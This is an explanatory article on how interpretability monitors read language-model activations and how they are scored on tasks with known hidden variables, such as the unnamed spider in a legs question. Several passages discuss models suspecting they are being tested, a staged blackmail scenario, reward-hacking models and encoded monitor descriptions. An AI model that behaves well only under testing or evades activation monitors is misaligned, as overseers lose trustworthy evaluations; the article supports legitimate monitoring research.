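# Testing concept monitors on tasks with known hidden variables

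## What a concept monitor is and why it must be tested on known answers

A concept monitor is a tool that reads a language model's internal state and reports which concepts the model is representing, including ones it never writes down. Developers already use such tools to examine new models before release. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) describes a case from the training of Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic researchers used a monitor to find transcripts in which the model appeared to reason about a grader, although the prompt did not mention grading and the model's output did not acknowledge it.

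To use readings like this in a release decision, someone has to know how often they are right. This is hard to measure because scoring a monitor requires an answer key, and none exists for most of what happens inside a language model. Researchers therefore build artificial tasks in which they know beforehand what the model has to represent.

### How a language model gets from a prompt to the next word

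A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities for the next token. Nearly all leading systems use an architecture called the transformer, which passes the input through a stack of layers, one after another.

At each token position the model holds a long list of numbers, and every layer reads this list and adds something to it. Researchers call this running state the residual stream. In slightly simplified notation from *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026), the update at layer $\ell$ is

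$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + a_\ell + f_\ell$$

where $h_\ell$ is the state after the layer, $a_\ell$ is the contribution of attention, which brings in information from other token positions, and $f_\ell$ is the contribution of a feed-forward network, which processes each position separately. At the start, the residual stream holds little more than the identity of the current token. After the last layer, the model multiplies it by a fixed matrix to get the vocabulary scores.

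An activation here means the list of numbers a model computes at one layer and one token position. Its length depends on the model. Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, has 34 layers, and *Softmax Reparameterization for Output-Head Quantization* (2026) lists its activations at 2,560 numbers each and its vocabulary at about 262,000 tokens. A ten-token prompt therefore produces 340 activations, or about 870,000 numbers, none of them labeled. A monitor has to turn some of these numbers into words.

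Token position matters as well as depth. In these models, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the last token of the prompt is the only one with access to the whole prompt. According to *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), that makes it the natural place to look for any computation that depends on the whole input.

A forward pass is one run through all the model's layers, and it produces one next token. To produce a longer text, the model appends the new token and runs again. Many models use this loop to reason by writing out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) explain in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that a sufficiently long series of dependent steps must pass through the text, where a person or a program has a chance to read it. This is because information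 moves only from earlier layers to later ones within a forward pass, so a late layer's result can reach the early layers only if the model writes it down as a token and reads it back as input.

Reasoning short enough to fit into the layers of one forward pass need not appear in the text at all. A model can also leave out of its written reasoning something that affected its answer. In an experiment with misleading hints, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) found that neither the written reasoning nor the answer acknowledged the hint in 11.8% of cases. Reading the text more carefully would not help in those cases, which is why a monitor that works on activations would be useful.

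### A question with a spider in the middle

A model given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" should predict "8" as the next token. To do this by reasoning, it must first identify the animal, a spider, and then look up its number of legs. Neither the prompt nor the output contains the word "spider". This running example comes from the July 2026 Anthropic paper *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*.

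The spider is the hidden variable of this task. A hidden variable is something that the task requires, that appears in neither the prompt nor the output, and whose value the researcher knows. The prompt stops where the number belongs, so the model has to supply the number in one forward pass and can't write "spiders have eight legs" first. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) uses the same method for birth-year questions that require the model to identify a second person the question doesn't name. Asking for that person first would split the problem into two ordinary questions and leave nothing hidden.

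In this example, the monitor must report "spider", or something plainly equivalent, from an activation between the prompt and the answer. It gets no credit for "animal", "legs" or "webs", because it could copy them from the prompt, or for "eight", because that is the output. A wrong animal such as "ant" counts as an error, and reporting nothing counts as a miss. Repeating this over a few hundred questions with the same structure gives the monitor a score.

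*J-Space* (2026), a tutorial on the Hugging Face platform, gives an example of a concept monitor's reading. It applies a lens, a kind of monitor that converts an activation into a ranked list of vocabulary tokens, to Gemma 3 4B on the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". "Spiders" appeared in the list at layer 21, the spider concept ranked first in layers 22 to 24, and body parts such as "legs" and "claws" replaced it at layer 25. We can check this reading because we already know that spiders spin webs.

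The marking rests on the assumption that the model represents the spider to reach its answer. A model that had memorised the sentence and its ending would print "8" without representing any animal, and a monitor that reported nothing would then be right. Designers of these tasks put much of their effort into preventing such shortcuts.

### A reading that nobody can mark

Suppose the monitor reports that "the model suspects it is being tested". Developers care a great deal about this report, because if a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, its test results don't show how it will behave in use.

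*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced a monitor that describes activations in free text and applied it to Claude Opus 4.6 in a staged scenario. The scenario tests whether the model will resort to blackmail when it learns that the engineer about to replace it is having an affair. In the transcript presented in the paper, the model did not blackmail the engineer and never mentioned in its written reasoning that it might be in a test. However, the monitor's description of its activations included the sentence "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

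The researchers say they cannot check such readings against ground truth, "because the model's underlying beliefs are unobservable". Neither the prompt nor the output is enough to establish whether the model suspects a test, because a model can take a staged scenario at face value and may decline to blackmail anyone whether or not it is suspicious. In the spider example, by contrast, the prompt and the output both constrain the intermediate concept. If the model had settled on an ant, we would expect it to answer 6.

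The same gap affects the statistics. Anthropic's summary of the work, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), reports that the monitor indicated the model was aware of being evaluated on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. For real conversations with users, the figure was under 1%. The contrast is suggestive, but nobody can say whether 26% is too high or too low. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had two people grade 186 of the monitor's descriptions by hand, and the automatic grader agreed with them 97% of the time. This checks how the grader read the descriptions, but not whether the descriptions were right about what the model believed.

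As an indirect test, the researchers changed the circumstances in ways that should raise or lower the model's suspicion that it was being tested, and checked whether the readings followed. They compared evaluations with real use, added or subtracted an activation pattern derived from prompts that told the model it was being tested, and rewrote evaluation prompts to look more realistic. The readings moved in the predicted direction in all three cases, although several of the differences from the rewriting were within noise. This is decent evidence that the monitor tracks something related to the suspicion, but it doesn't establish what level of suspicion a given reading represents. The researchers warn against taking a reading of 20% to mean that the model holds the belief 20% of the time.

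One of their results shows why an answer key would be useful. In the blackmail scenario, the model sometimes wrote that it suspected a test, yet the monitor detected less awareness than was evident from the text. This is probably partly because the researchers sampled only fifty tokens from responses that were thousands of tokens long. But descriptions of tokens right next to the written suspicion did not mention it either. The failure was visible only because the model wrote down its suspicion, and a monitor isn't needed when the suspicion is already in the text.

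Another approach is to train a model so that its suspicion of being tested visibly affects its output. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained coding models to use Python type hints (optional labels in program code) more often in contexts that resemble an evaluation than in contexts that resemble ordinary use. When they suppressed every detected mention of testing in their main model's written reasoning, a gap of 7.0% in the use of type hints remained, and in a smaller model the gap was 65.3%. The models therefore still distinguished the two kinds of context, which gives researchers something to check a monitor against. But the models may represent the difference either as "this is a test" or as some surface feature that the test-like prompts share.

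### What it means to say that a monitor "detects" a concept

Even with the spider, where the right answer is beyond dispute, the claim that a monitor detects the concept runs together three separate questions.

Researchers call a concept such as "spider" decodable if the activations contain enough information for some method to recover it. But a lot of the information that can be recovered from an activation may play no part in the answer. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) lists this among the known failings of probes, the small classifiers that researchers train to recognise a concept in activations, because a probe can pick up correlations that the network itself does not use.

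A concept can be readable in a model's representations even when the model isn't using it. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares such a concept to a scoreboard, which tracks a game without affecting it. To find out whether a model uses a concept, researchers alter its representation and see whether the answer changes. When they replaced spider with ant, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 6, the number of legs an ant has. In another experiment in *Verbalizable Representations*, the model received passages, including one in Spanish, with various tasks and without being told the language. The name of the language was about equally readable across the tasks. Replacing Spanish with French changed the answer when the model had to name the language or a famous author who wrote in it, but when the task was to continue the passage, the model still wrote fluent Spanish. A monitor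 that reported "Spanish" during the continuation would have correctly identified a concept the model represented, but it would have been a mistake to infer that this representation was steering the text.

A monitor can name the right concept without having read it from the model. Some monitors, the activation verbalizers, are language models themselves. Such a monitor could recover the words of the prompt from the activation, solve the riddle itself and print "spider", whether or not the monitored model had solved it. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, found that this problem affects benchmarks already in use. On a set of fact-retrieval tasks, language models that saw only the text scored on average at least as well as verbalizers that had the activations. A high score on those tasks is therefore not enough to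 show that a verbalizer read the answer from the monitored model rather than producing it itself.

Free-text monitors also make things up. One description that Anthropic published quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" from a text that did not contain it. Anyone can catch that mistake by reading the text. A false claim about the model's reasoning could sound just as plausible, but a researcher would have nothing to check it against unless they had arranged beforehand to know the answer.

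### Three ways to arrange a known answer

Bazzani and Mossing end their study by asking for more tests that resemble real audits and still have "readily available ground truth". Existing tasks fall into three families.

- **Questions that chain two familiar facts.** The spider prompt belongs here: common knowledge fixes the unspoken middle item, and the researcher needs only a model that knows both facts.
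- **Questions that chain invented facts.** Researchers first fine-tune a model, that is, train it further, on made-up statements, so that it cannot have memorised the question together with its answer from earlier text.
- **Variables planted in a model or a prompt.** A researcher might, for instance, train a model to keep a particular word secret and then see whether the monitor's report gives the word away.

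## How probes, lenses and activation verbalizers read a concept

The monitors tested on these tasks all take an activation $h_\ell$ from some layer $\ell$ and turn it into something a person can read. Most rely on the idea that a model represents a concept as a direction, a fixed pattern across the activation's numbers that can be present more or less strongly. Researchers measure how strongly with the inner product, which multiplies each number in the activation by the matching number in the pattern and adds up the results. The monitors differ in how they find the pattern for a concept such as "spider" and in how much the researcher has to know in advance.

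### Linear probes

To build a probe for "spider", researchers collect texts, label each one according to whether it involves a spider, and record the model's activation on each. They then fit weights that predict the labels from the activations. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of AI models, give the formula for a linear probe as

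$$\hat{y} = g(W h_\ell + b)$$

where $W$ and $b$ are the fitted numbers and $\hat{y}$ is the prediction. For a yes-or-no concept, $W$ is a single row of weights and $g$ squeezes the result into a probability. A spider probe for Gemma 3 4B would therefore consist of 2,560 weights and one constant. There is an even simpler recipe, which takes the average activation on texts with the concept, subtracts the average on texts without it, and uses the difference as the direction.

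The labels make a probe easy to score and let it run with little compute, but they limit it to concepts that someone thought of beforehand and could find examples of. If the model represents an ant, a spider probe returns a low score but doesn't identify the ant. The labels also usually describe the text rather than the model's state. If every positive example contains the word "spider", the probe may learn to detect the word and then fail on a prompt that involves a spider without mentioning it.

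Researchers can replace the probe's single layer of weights with a small neural network, which can detect more complicated patterns. But a flexible enough probe can compute the property itself from other information in the activation. Barez and colleagues recommend retraining the probe on randomly assigned labels as a control. If it still scores well, its success on the real labels may come from its capacity to memorise.

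### The logit lens and the tuned lens

A lens needs no list of concepts from the researcher because it uses the model's own vocabulary. The model's last step rescales the final activation and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which has one row of numbers for each token. The logit lens, which a researcher writing as nostalgebraist proposed in 2020, applies the same two operations to an activation from an earlier layer:

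$$\text{logit lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{norm}(h_\ell))$$

Here norm is the rescaling, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Sorting the tokens by probability gives a ranked list. The method requires no training.

The logit lens works only to the extent that earlier layers store concepts along the same directions as the last layer, and the architecture doesn't guarantee that they do. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) explains that the direction for a concept can differ from layer to layer, depending on what suits the next steps of the computation, and must match $W_U$ only near the end. Suppose activations have just two numbers, and the last layer represents "spider" as (0, 1) but a middle layer represents it as (1, 0). The inner product of the two is zero, so the logit lens would miss the concept in the middle layer.

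The tuned lens tries to fix this by learning a translation for each layer, consisting of a matrix $A_\ell$ and a constant $b_\ell$:

$$\text{tuned lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}(W_U(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell))$$

Researchers train the translation to make the lens's probabilities match the model's final output as closely as possible. They measure the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The training targets are the model's own predictions on ordinary text, so nobody has to label any concepts.

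That target is poorly suited to finding hidden variables. On the spider prompt, a tuned lens would get its best possible score by ranking "8" first at every layer, and ranking "spider" first at any layer would lower that score. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Wes Gurnee and colleagues report that the tuned lens does tend to predict the output early instead of showing intermediate steps. In roughly the first third of the layers, they traced its advantage over the logit lens to the constant $b_\ell$ alone. This constant is the same for every activation, so the improvement there did not come from what the model was representing.

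### The Jacobian lens

The same paper introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which also translates between layers but gets its translation from cause and effect inside the model. If we nudge one number in an activation at layer $\ell$, the later layers carry the change forward and the final activations shift a little. The Jacobian is the table of all these sensitivities. Its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ gives the change in the $i$-th number of the final activation per unit of change in the $j$-th number of the earlier one. The J-lens averages this table over token positions and over a large set of prompts:

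$$J_\ell = \underset{\text{prompts},\; s \ge t}{\text{average}}\;\frac{\partial h_{L,s}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}$$

Here $L$ is the last layer, $t$ is the position of the nudge, and $s$ is the same position or any later one, so the average includes effects on words that the model might produce only later. Researchers then read an activation with

$$\text{J-lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell))$$

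In the two-number example, $J_\ell$ would turn (1, 0) into (0, 1), and "spider" would rank first. If $J_\ell$ leaves every activation unchanged, the formula reduces to the logit lens.

The averaging matters because the effect of a concept depends on what the model is doing with it. In the spider prompt, the later layers convert the animal into a number of legs, so strengthening the spider representation should mainly make "8" more likely. A Jacobian from that prompt alone would tend to translate "spider" as "8". Over many unrelated texts, such specific uses should largely average out, leaving the representation's general tendency to make the model talk about spiders. Gurnee and colleagues averaged over 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens, but found only modest gains beyond the first ten sequences or so.

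To fit the lens, researchers run unlabeled prompts through the frozen model and compute the derivatives backwards from the end (*U-Space*, 2026). For Gemma 3 4B, each layer's matrix would have 2,560 rows and columns, or about 6.6 million entries. Once the matrix is fitted, each reading takes one extra matrix multiplication. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) notes that a token's rank depends only on the inner product between the activation and a fixed direction for that token. The J-lens thus supplies something like a ready-made probe for every token in the vocabulary. *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) extends the method beyond transformers to Mamba models, which carry a running state from token to token instead of using attention.

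Researchers still have to process a ranked list before they can use it to judge, for example, whether the model suspects a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) adds up the probability that the J-lens assigns to a group of tokens related to evaluation, and measures how well the total predicts a behaviour that the researchers built into the model. Researchers have to choose the tokens, which reintroduces some of their expectations.

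The lens's lists are mostly noise in about the first third of the layers, and in the last few they show only the upcoming output. Some lists in between also make no sense to a human reader, and Gurnee and colleagues do not know whether this is noise or meaning they failed to recognise. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* attributes part of the noise to the averaging, which mixes token positions where the model is doing very different things. A list can also contain "spider", "legs" and "eight" without showing how they relate.

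The most serious limit for testing is that the J-lens can name only single-token concepts. Claude's tokenizer splits "blackmail", so the lens shows "black" and "ext", and its closest output for "photosynthesis" is "phot". A reader who expects the full word can guess it from the fragment, but a scoring program needs a rule for whether a fragment counts. Test designers can avoid the problem by choosing single-token concepts, such as spiders instead of photosynthesis, but then they test the lens only where it works best.

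In 2026, Gurnee and colleagues tried two remedies. For the template lens, they had Claude write short passages leading up to each of about 12,700 common words without using the word itself. The direction for a word $w$ is then

$$t_w = (\Sigma_\ell + \lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_w - \mu)$$

where $\mu_w$ is the average activation just before $w$ would appear, $\mu$ is the average over all passages, and the first factor corrects for the ways activations vary in general. (The term $\lambda I$ is a small adjustment that keeps the calculation stable.) This lens can return "blackmail" and "photosynthesis" whole. But it learns from contexts in which the model is about to say the word, and like the tuned lens it sometimes skips to the answer. Their other remedy, the oracle lens, trains additional models to propose whole phrases. On the blackmail scenario it produced "blackmail him by revealing", at the cost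 of fine-tuning two extra models.

### Activation oracles

To get full sentences, researchers use a language model as the monitor. The simplest version needs no training. Patchscopes (2024), for example, gives the model a prompt such as "cat → cat; 135 → 135; hello → hello; ?" and replaces its internal state at the question mark with the activation under study. If the model continues the pattern, it outputs a word for whatever the activation represents. According to Barez and colleagues, this can lose or distort information because the inserted activation is unlike those that normally occur at that position.

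LatentQA, which Pan, Chen and Steinhardt introduced in 2024, trains a model to answer questions about activations. To get activations whose content they already know, the researchers give the model an instruction, such as to show "a brief sense of triumphant hubris" in its next reply, and record its activations. They then fine-tune a copy of the model to answer questions about those activations, such as how the assistant will craft its responses, using the instruction to determine the correct answers.

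Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, broadened the training and gave the method its current name. An activation oracle is a fine-tuned copy of the monitored model. Its prompt contains the number of the layer, one placeholder token for each activation, and a question in plain English. After the oracle's second layer, the researchers add the activation $v$ to the oracle's own state $h$ at the placeholder:

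$$h' = h + \lVert h \rVert \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

The double bars stand for the length of a vector. The formula rescales the activation to match the length of the state it joins, so activations from different layers have comparable strength.

About a million training examples came from three kinds of task. The first used the LatentQA conversations, in which a hidden system prompt might tell the assistant to act like a pirate and the oracle has to describe the assistant's tone. Sometimes the activations came only from the user's message, so the oracle had to find traces of an instruction given elsewhere. The second turned seven labeled datasets into yes-or-no questions, such as whether a film review was positive. In the third, the oracle had to predict up to twenty tokens before or after the activations, a task for which unlimited examples can be made from any text. Training an oracle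 for Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, took ten hours on one GPU or the equivalent.

In all three tasks, the right answer lies in a text or label that the researchers already have. None of the tasks trains the oracle to report an unspoken step of reasoning, because nobody has a large collection of activations labelled with such steps. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues see this as the core limitation of supervised verbalizers, which can only learn from cases where someone knows what the activation contains and must generalise to everything else. Karvonen and colleagues did find generalisation. Their oracles recovered some secret words from models that other researchers had trained to conceal them, although the oracles had not been trained on activations from any fine-tuned model.

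An oracle can express almost anything, but its answers don't show how confident it is, as *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) notes. The scores behind the words provide some of this information. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) found that oracles based on Qwen often answered "No" to everything, which on one task gave an accuracy of 0.50, no better than chance. Ranking the same cases by the gap between the oracle's scores for "Yes" and "No" gave 0.83, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. An oracle's failure to name a concept also doesn't prove that the concept is absent. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes between a concept being present in an activation and an oracle being able to put it into words.

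Simple rephrasing of the question shifted scores by about 10% in either direction when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested their own oracles. A question also suggests what a plausible answer would look like, which makes guessing easier.

Bauer and colleagues traced part of the guessing to LatentQA. Many of its questions are about details of a complicated prompt that the activation probably doesn't contain, so training on them rewards making something up. To replace it, they had another model split the monitored model's written reasoning in two and write a question about the second part. The question had to be hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from its activations. This raised the chance-adjusted score on their benchmark from 0.244 to 0.310. Feeding in five neighbouring layers as well, using more text written by the monitored model and strengthening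 the inserted activation raised it to 0.435. They describe the capability gains as marginal, but the new oracles gave more specific answers and invented fewer details.

### Natural language autoencoders

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues monitored Claude Opus 4.6 in the blackmail scenario with a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which takes no question as input. An NLA consists of two copies of the monitored model, trained together so that one describes an activation in English and the other reconstructs the activation from that description.

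The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt in which the activation takes the place of one token, and writes a description of four or five short passages. The reconstructor, which keeps only the layers up to the one under study, reads the description without access to the activation and produces an estimate $\hat{h}_\ell$ of it. Training minimises the average squared distance between the two:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h_\ell - \hat{h}_\ell \rVert^2$$

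The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, and the verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes the ones that led to better reconstructions more likely.

Starting from plain copies of the model didn't work, because the verbalizer had never received such activations as input and produced nonsense. For a warm start, the researchers cut off texts at random points and asked Claude Opus 4.5 what a language model must be "thinking about" at the cut. For a passage about Korean history that broke off in the middle of "Annals of the Joseon", Opus wrote, among other things, that the name of the dynasty needed completing. The researchers trained the verbalizer to produce such summaries from activations, and the reconstructor to do the reverse. Opus saw only the text, so these first descriptions are informed guesses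 about what a model would represent, and the researchers accept that this introduces unknown biases. Later training penalizes descriptions that stray too far from the initial style, which keeps them in readable English.

To report how good the reconstructions are, the researchers use the fraction of variance explained:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h_\ell - \hat{h}_\ell \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h_\ell - \bar{h}_\ell \rVert^2}$$

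The denominator of the FVE is the error from always predicting the average activation $\bar{h}_\ell$. An NLA that does no better than this baseline has an FVE of 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1. If the baseline's error is 1.0 and the NLA's is 0.3, the FVE is 0.7. The warm start alone typically reached 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8.

An NLA can reveal a concept that nobody thought to look for, which is its main advantage over a probe or an oracle. But it reads only one layer, and the choice of layer can determine what it finds. On a model trained to exploit flaws in its grading system, descriptions from an NLA just before the middle of the network mentioned those flaws in general terms, while descriptions from one two-thirds of the way through did not. NLAs also take a lot of compute. For Gemma 3 27B, the reinforcement learning took a day and a half on sixteen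 GPUs. Each description is about 500 tokens long, so it is impractical to run an NLA on every token of a long transcript.

### Where the known answers enter

| Monitor | What researchers fit it to | Output | Where ground truth enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Labeled examples of one concept | A score for that concept | Training and testing |
| Logit lens | Nothing | Ranked tokens | Testing only |
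| Tuned lens | The model's final predictions | Ranked tokens | Testing only |
| Jacobian lens | Derivatives on unlabeled text | Ranked tokens | Testing only |
| Activation oracle | Questions with known answers, and nearby text | An answer in words | Training and testing |
| Natural language autoencoder | The activations themselves, after a warm start on another model's summaries | A description in words | Testing only |

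"Ground truth" in the table means independent knowledge of which concept an activation represents. The tuned lens is trained on the model's output, and the NLA on its activations. Neither target is ground truth, but both are available for any text, so researchers can train on as much text as their resources allow. Training can therefore score well on its own objective without anyone checking whether the concepts are right. If an NLA is evaluated only by its FVE, neither its training nor its testing uses ground truth.

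### What reconstruction error leaves open

Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a high FVE does not establish that the descriptions are true, because successful reconstruction only requires the text to identify the activation. A library's shelf mark similarly leads a librarian to the right book without describing what is in it.

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, turns this into a short proof. Write $V$ for the verbalizer and $R$ for the reconstructor, and let $\sigma$ be any consistent relabelling of texts, such as swapping "spider" and "ant" wherever they occur. Now apply $\sigma$ to everything the verbalizer writes, and have the reconstructor undo it before reading. The relabelling cancels:

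$$(R \circ \sigma^{-1}) \circ (\sigma \circ V) = R \circ V$$

The reconstructions and the FVE are unchanged, but a reader of the descriptions would now see "ant" wherever the model represented a spider. Even a perfect reconstruction score can't rule this out.

The proof shows that such codes are possible but leaves open whether training produces them. In some early runs without the warm start, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw the text turn into gibberish while the FVE kept rising. They found little sign of a private code in their finished NLAs. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly, so the reconstructor evidently used the ordinary meaning of the words.

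An NLA's description can be false even when its words have their ordinary meaning. Denamganaï cites an experiment in which Zhang and Turner began training an NLA on implausible descriptions. It reached an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for a standard NLA, but judges found only 0.7% of its claims plausible, compared with 7.6% for the standard one, which is also low.

Part of the reason may be that the objective rewards descriptions that are close but wrong. Training compares each reconstruction with one target and does not require the description to rule out similar alternatives. "Ant" is wrong for a spider, but it probably leads to a better reconstruction than "trombone". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a similar pattern when they deleted individual claims from descriptions. Removing true claims damaged the reconstruction most, and removing false claims related to the topic damaged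 it more than removing unrelated false claims, though both trends were noisy.

Reconstruction is still a useful training signal. As FVE rose during training, the descriptions got better at conveying information that the researchers knew the activations should contain. The improvement was sometimes small, as on one set of classification questions where the score for Opus 4.6 went from 83% to 86%. The rate of false claims about the text stayed roughly flat throughout training. Comparing FVE between NLAs is less informative. The NLA for Opus 4.6 had a lower FVE than those for two smaller Claude models but did best on four of the five tests, although differences between the models may explain this.

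## When a task fixes what a model must compute

All of these tasks rest on the same argument. In the notation of Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, $x$ is the input, $z = f(x)$ is the hidden variable and $y = g(z)$ is the answer. In the spider prompt, $x$ is the phrase "the animal that spins webs", $f$ identifies the animal, $z$ is the spider and $g$ looks up its legs. The argument then runs:

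1. The model answers correctly more often than guessing allows.
2. It has not stored the answer to the whole question.
3. Every remaining route from $x$ to $y$ passes through $z$.

If the premises are true, the model computed $z$ at least some of the time, but each premise can be false.

### Guesses and stored answers

Suppose a model answers 80% of a large set of yes-or-no questions correctly, and guesses at random whenever it can't work out the answer. If $k$ is the share it works out, then

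$$k + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-k) = 0.8$$

which gives $k = 0.6$. The other 20 percentage points are luck, so a quarter of the correct answers are guesses. The model need not have computed the hidden variable in those cases, so the answer key may be wrong about them. Questions with many possible answers reduce this problem.

A model can sometimes give the correct answer without computing the hidden variable, because some answers are much more common than others. Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, give the example of a prompt that asks for the host country of the Summer Olympics in Scarlett Johansson's year of birth. The prompt ends with "the country of", after which a model might favour the correct answer, the United States, whoever the question is about. Any estimate of how often a model would be right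 by chance has to allow for this. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, shuffled the correct answers among the questions and compared the model's loss (a measure of how improbable it finds a text) on the real and shuffled answers. If a model has learned only which answers are common, the two losses will be about the same.

The Johansson question also shows how the second premise can fail. Johansson is American, so her name and "United States" probably occur together in many training documents, and a model could connect them without representing 1984. Yang and colleagues found that 85% of the questions in an earlier test set could be answered through shortcuts like this. Most developers don't publish their training data, so outsiders can rarely check what a model has stored. But they can remove questions whose starting entity and answer appear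 together in public text, or use invented facts instead.

A model can also do the reasoning even when it has a stored answer. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They found a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin alongside a shortcut, both active in the same forward pass. When they replaced the representation of Texas with that of California, the model output "Sacramento". So if the second premise fails, the model may still have computed the hidden variable, but we can no longer prove it from the task.

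### Is 38 + 57 even?

The obvious way to answer this question is to add the numbers and check whether the sum, 95, is odd. The sum looks like a good hidden variable because it appears in neither the prompt nor the output, and few texts are likely to contain this exact question.

But a sum is even exactly when both numbers are even or both are odd:

$$(a + b) \bmod 2 = \big((a \bmod 2) + (b \bmod 2)\big) \bmod 2$$

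The last digits are 8 and 7, one even and one odd, so the sum is odd. The other digits don't matter, so 138 + 957 is also odd. A model that checks only the last digits can answer every question of this form without representing any of the sums. If a monitor reported "95" for such a model, it would be wrong about what the model computed but would be scored as correct because 95 matches the answer key.

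Language models contain the parts for such a method. Lindsey and colleagues found that when Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, one pathway estimates the sum while another uses the 6 and the 9 to work out that it ends in 5. The second pathway alone would be enough to tell whether the sum is even. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found two neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that deal specifically with parity. One fires when the model adds an even and an odd number, and the other only when it adds two even numbers. Switching both off shifted probability towards neighbouring numbers of the wrong parity. These experiments concerned ordinary addition, so they don't show that a model would use these parts to answer our question.

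The last-digit method no longer works if we ask a different question about the same sum, such as the first letter of 38 + 57 written out in words. The model now has to work out that the sum is in the nineties. It still doesn't have to compute 95, because every number from 90 to 99 starts with "n" and a rough estimate is enough.

A model can often also reach the answer by an algebraically equivalent route. One of Khandelwal and Pavlick's tasks is to add 10 to a number and double the result. For 699, the expected intermediate value is 709, but a model could double first, get 1,398, and add 20. Both routes give 1,418, so the researchers looked for either intermediate value.

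Models seem to answer some two-step questions without an intermediate step. One study of Llama 3 3B used the logit lens to look for intermediate concepts in questions that the model answered correctly, along with each of their steps. The antonym showed up in nearly every case when the model had to give the Spanish word for a word's antonym, but the director showed up in almost none when it had to give the birth year of a film's director. How often the intermediate concept appeared was closely related to how well a single fixed shift could map the model's representations of the inputs to those of the answers ($r^2 = 0.65$ across tasks). Where such a shift fits well, the model may be able to go straight from film to year.

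The logit lens can miss a concept that is represented in an unfamiliar format, so Khandelwal and Pavlick also moved activations from one question to another. In the antonym tasks, inserting an activation from a question about one word made the model more likely to answer the other question with the translated antonym of that word. Effects were weaker in examples where the lens had shown little trace of an intermediate concept. This is evidence, though not proof, that the model sometimes skips the intermediate step.

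The third premise is the hardest to establish because it covers every possible algorithm, and researchers can rule out only those they have thought of. Khandelwal and Pavlick accept that some of their tasks may be "solved by algorithms that we do not consider".

### Determined, required and represented

The parity example shows why we have to distinguish three properties of a variable. The input *determines* a variable if it fixes the variable's value, given ordinary facts about the world. The task *requires* the variable if every reliable way of answering involves computing it. The model *represents* the variable if its activations carry the value. The input 38 + 57 determines the sum, 95, but also the product, 2,166, which nobody would expect a model to compute here.

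A model can represent something that the task doesn't require. To find the month six months after August, Llama 3.1 8B treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February, although the task could also be solved by counting around a circle of twelve months. Feucht and colleagues showed this by moving part of the activation from month questions into addition problems, where the model then gave sums such as 14. A researcher who assumed that the model counts around the circle would mark a monitor's report of "14" as an error.

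In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained small networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentences in the past tense, so that tense could not help with the task. A probe on one of these networks could still tell past from present in new sentences 82.8% of the time, where chance was 50%. For the same kind of network trained on mixed tenses, the figure was 82.9%. Much of this information probably came from the ready-made word representations that the networks started with. These networks are older and simpler than today's language models, but the experiment shows that successfully decoding a property is no evidence that the task requires it.

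Conversely, a task can depend on a variable that a particular monitor doesn't show. *Verbalizable Representations* describes passages broken into lines of roughly equal length, which Claude continued with line breaks in about the right places. To do this, Claude must at least roughly track line length, but no numbers appeared in the Jacobian lens. When the researchers asked Claude directly for the length of a line, numbers appeared at twenty positions in one such passage.

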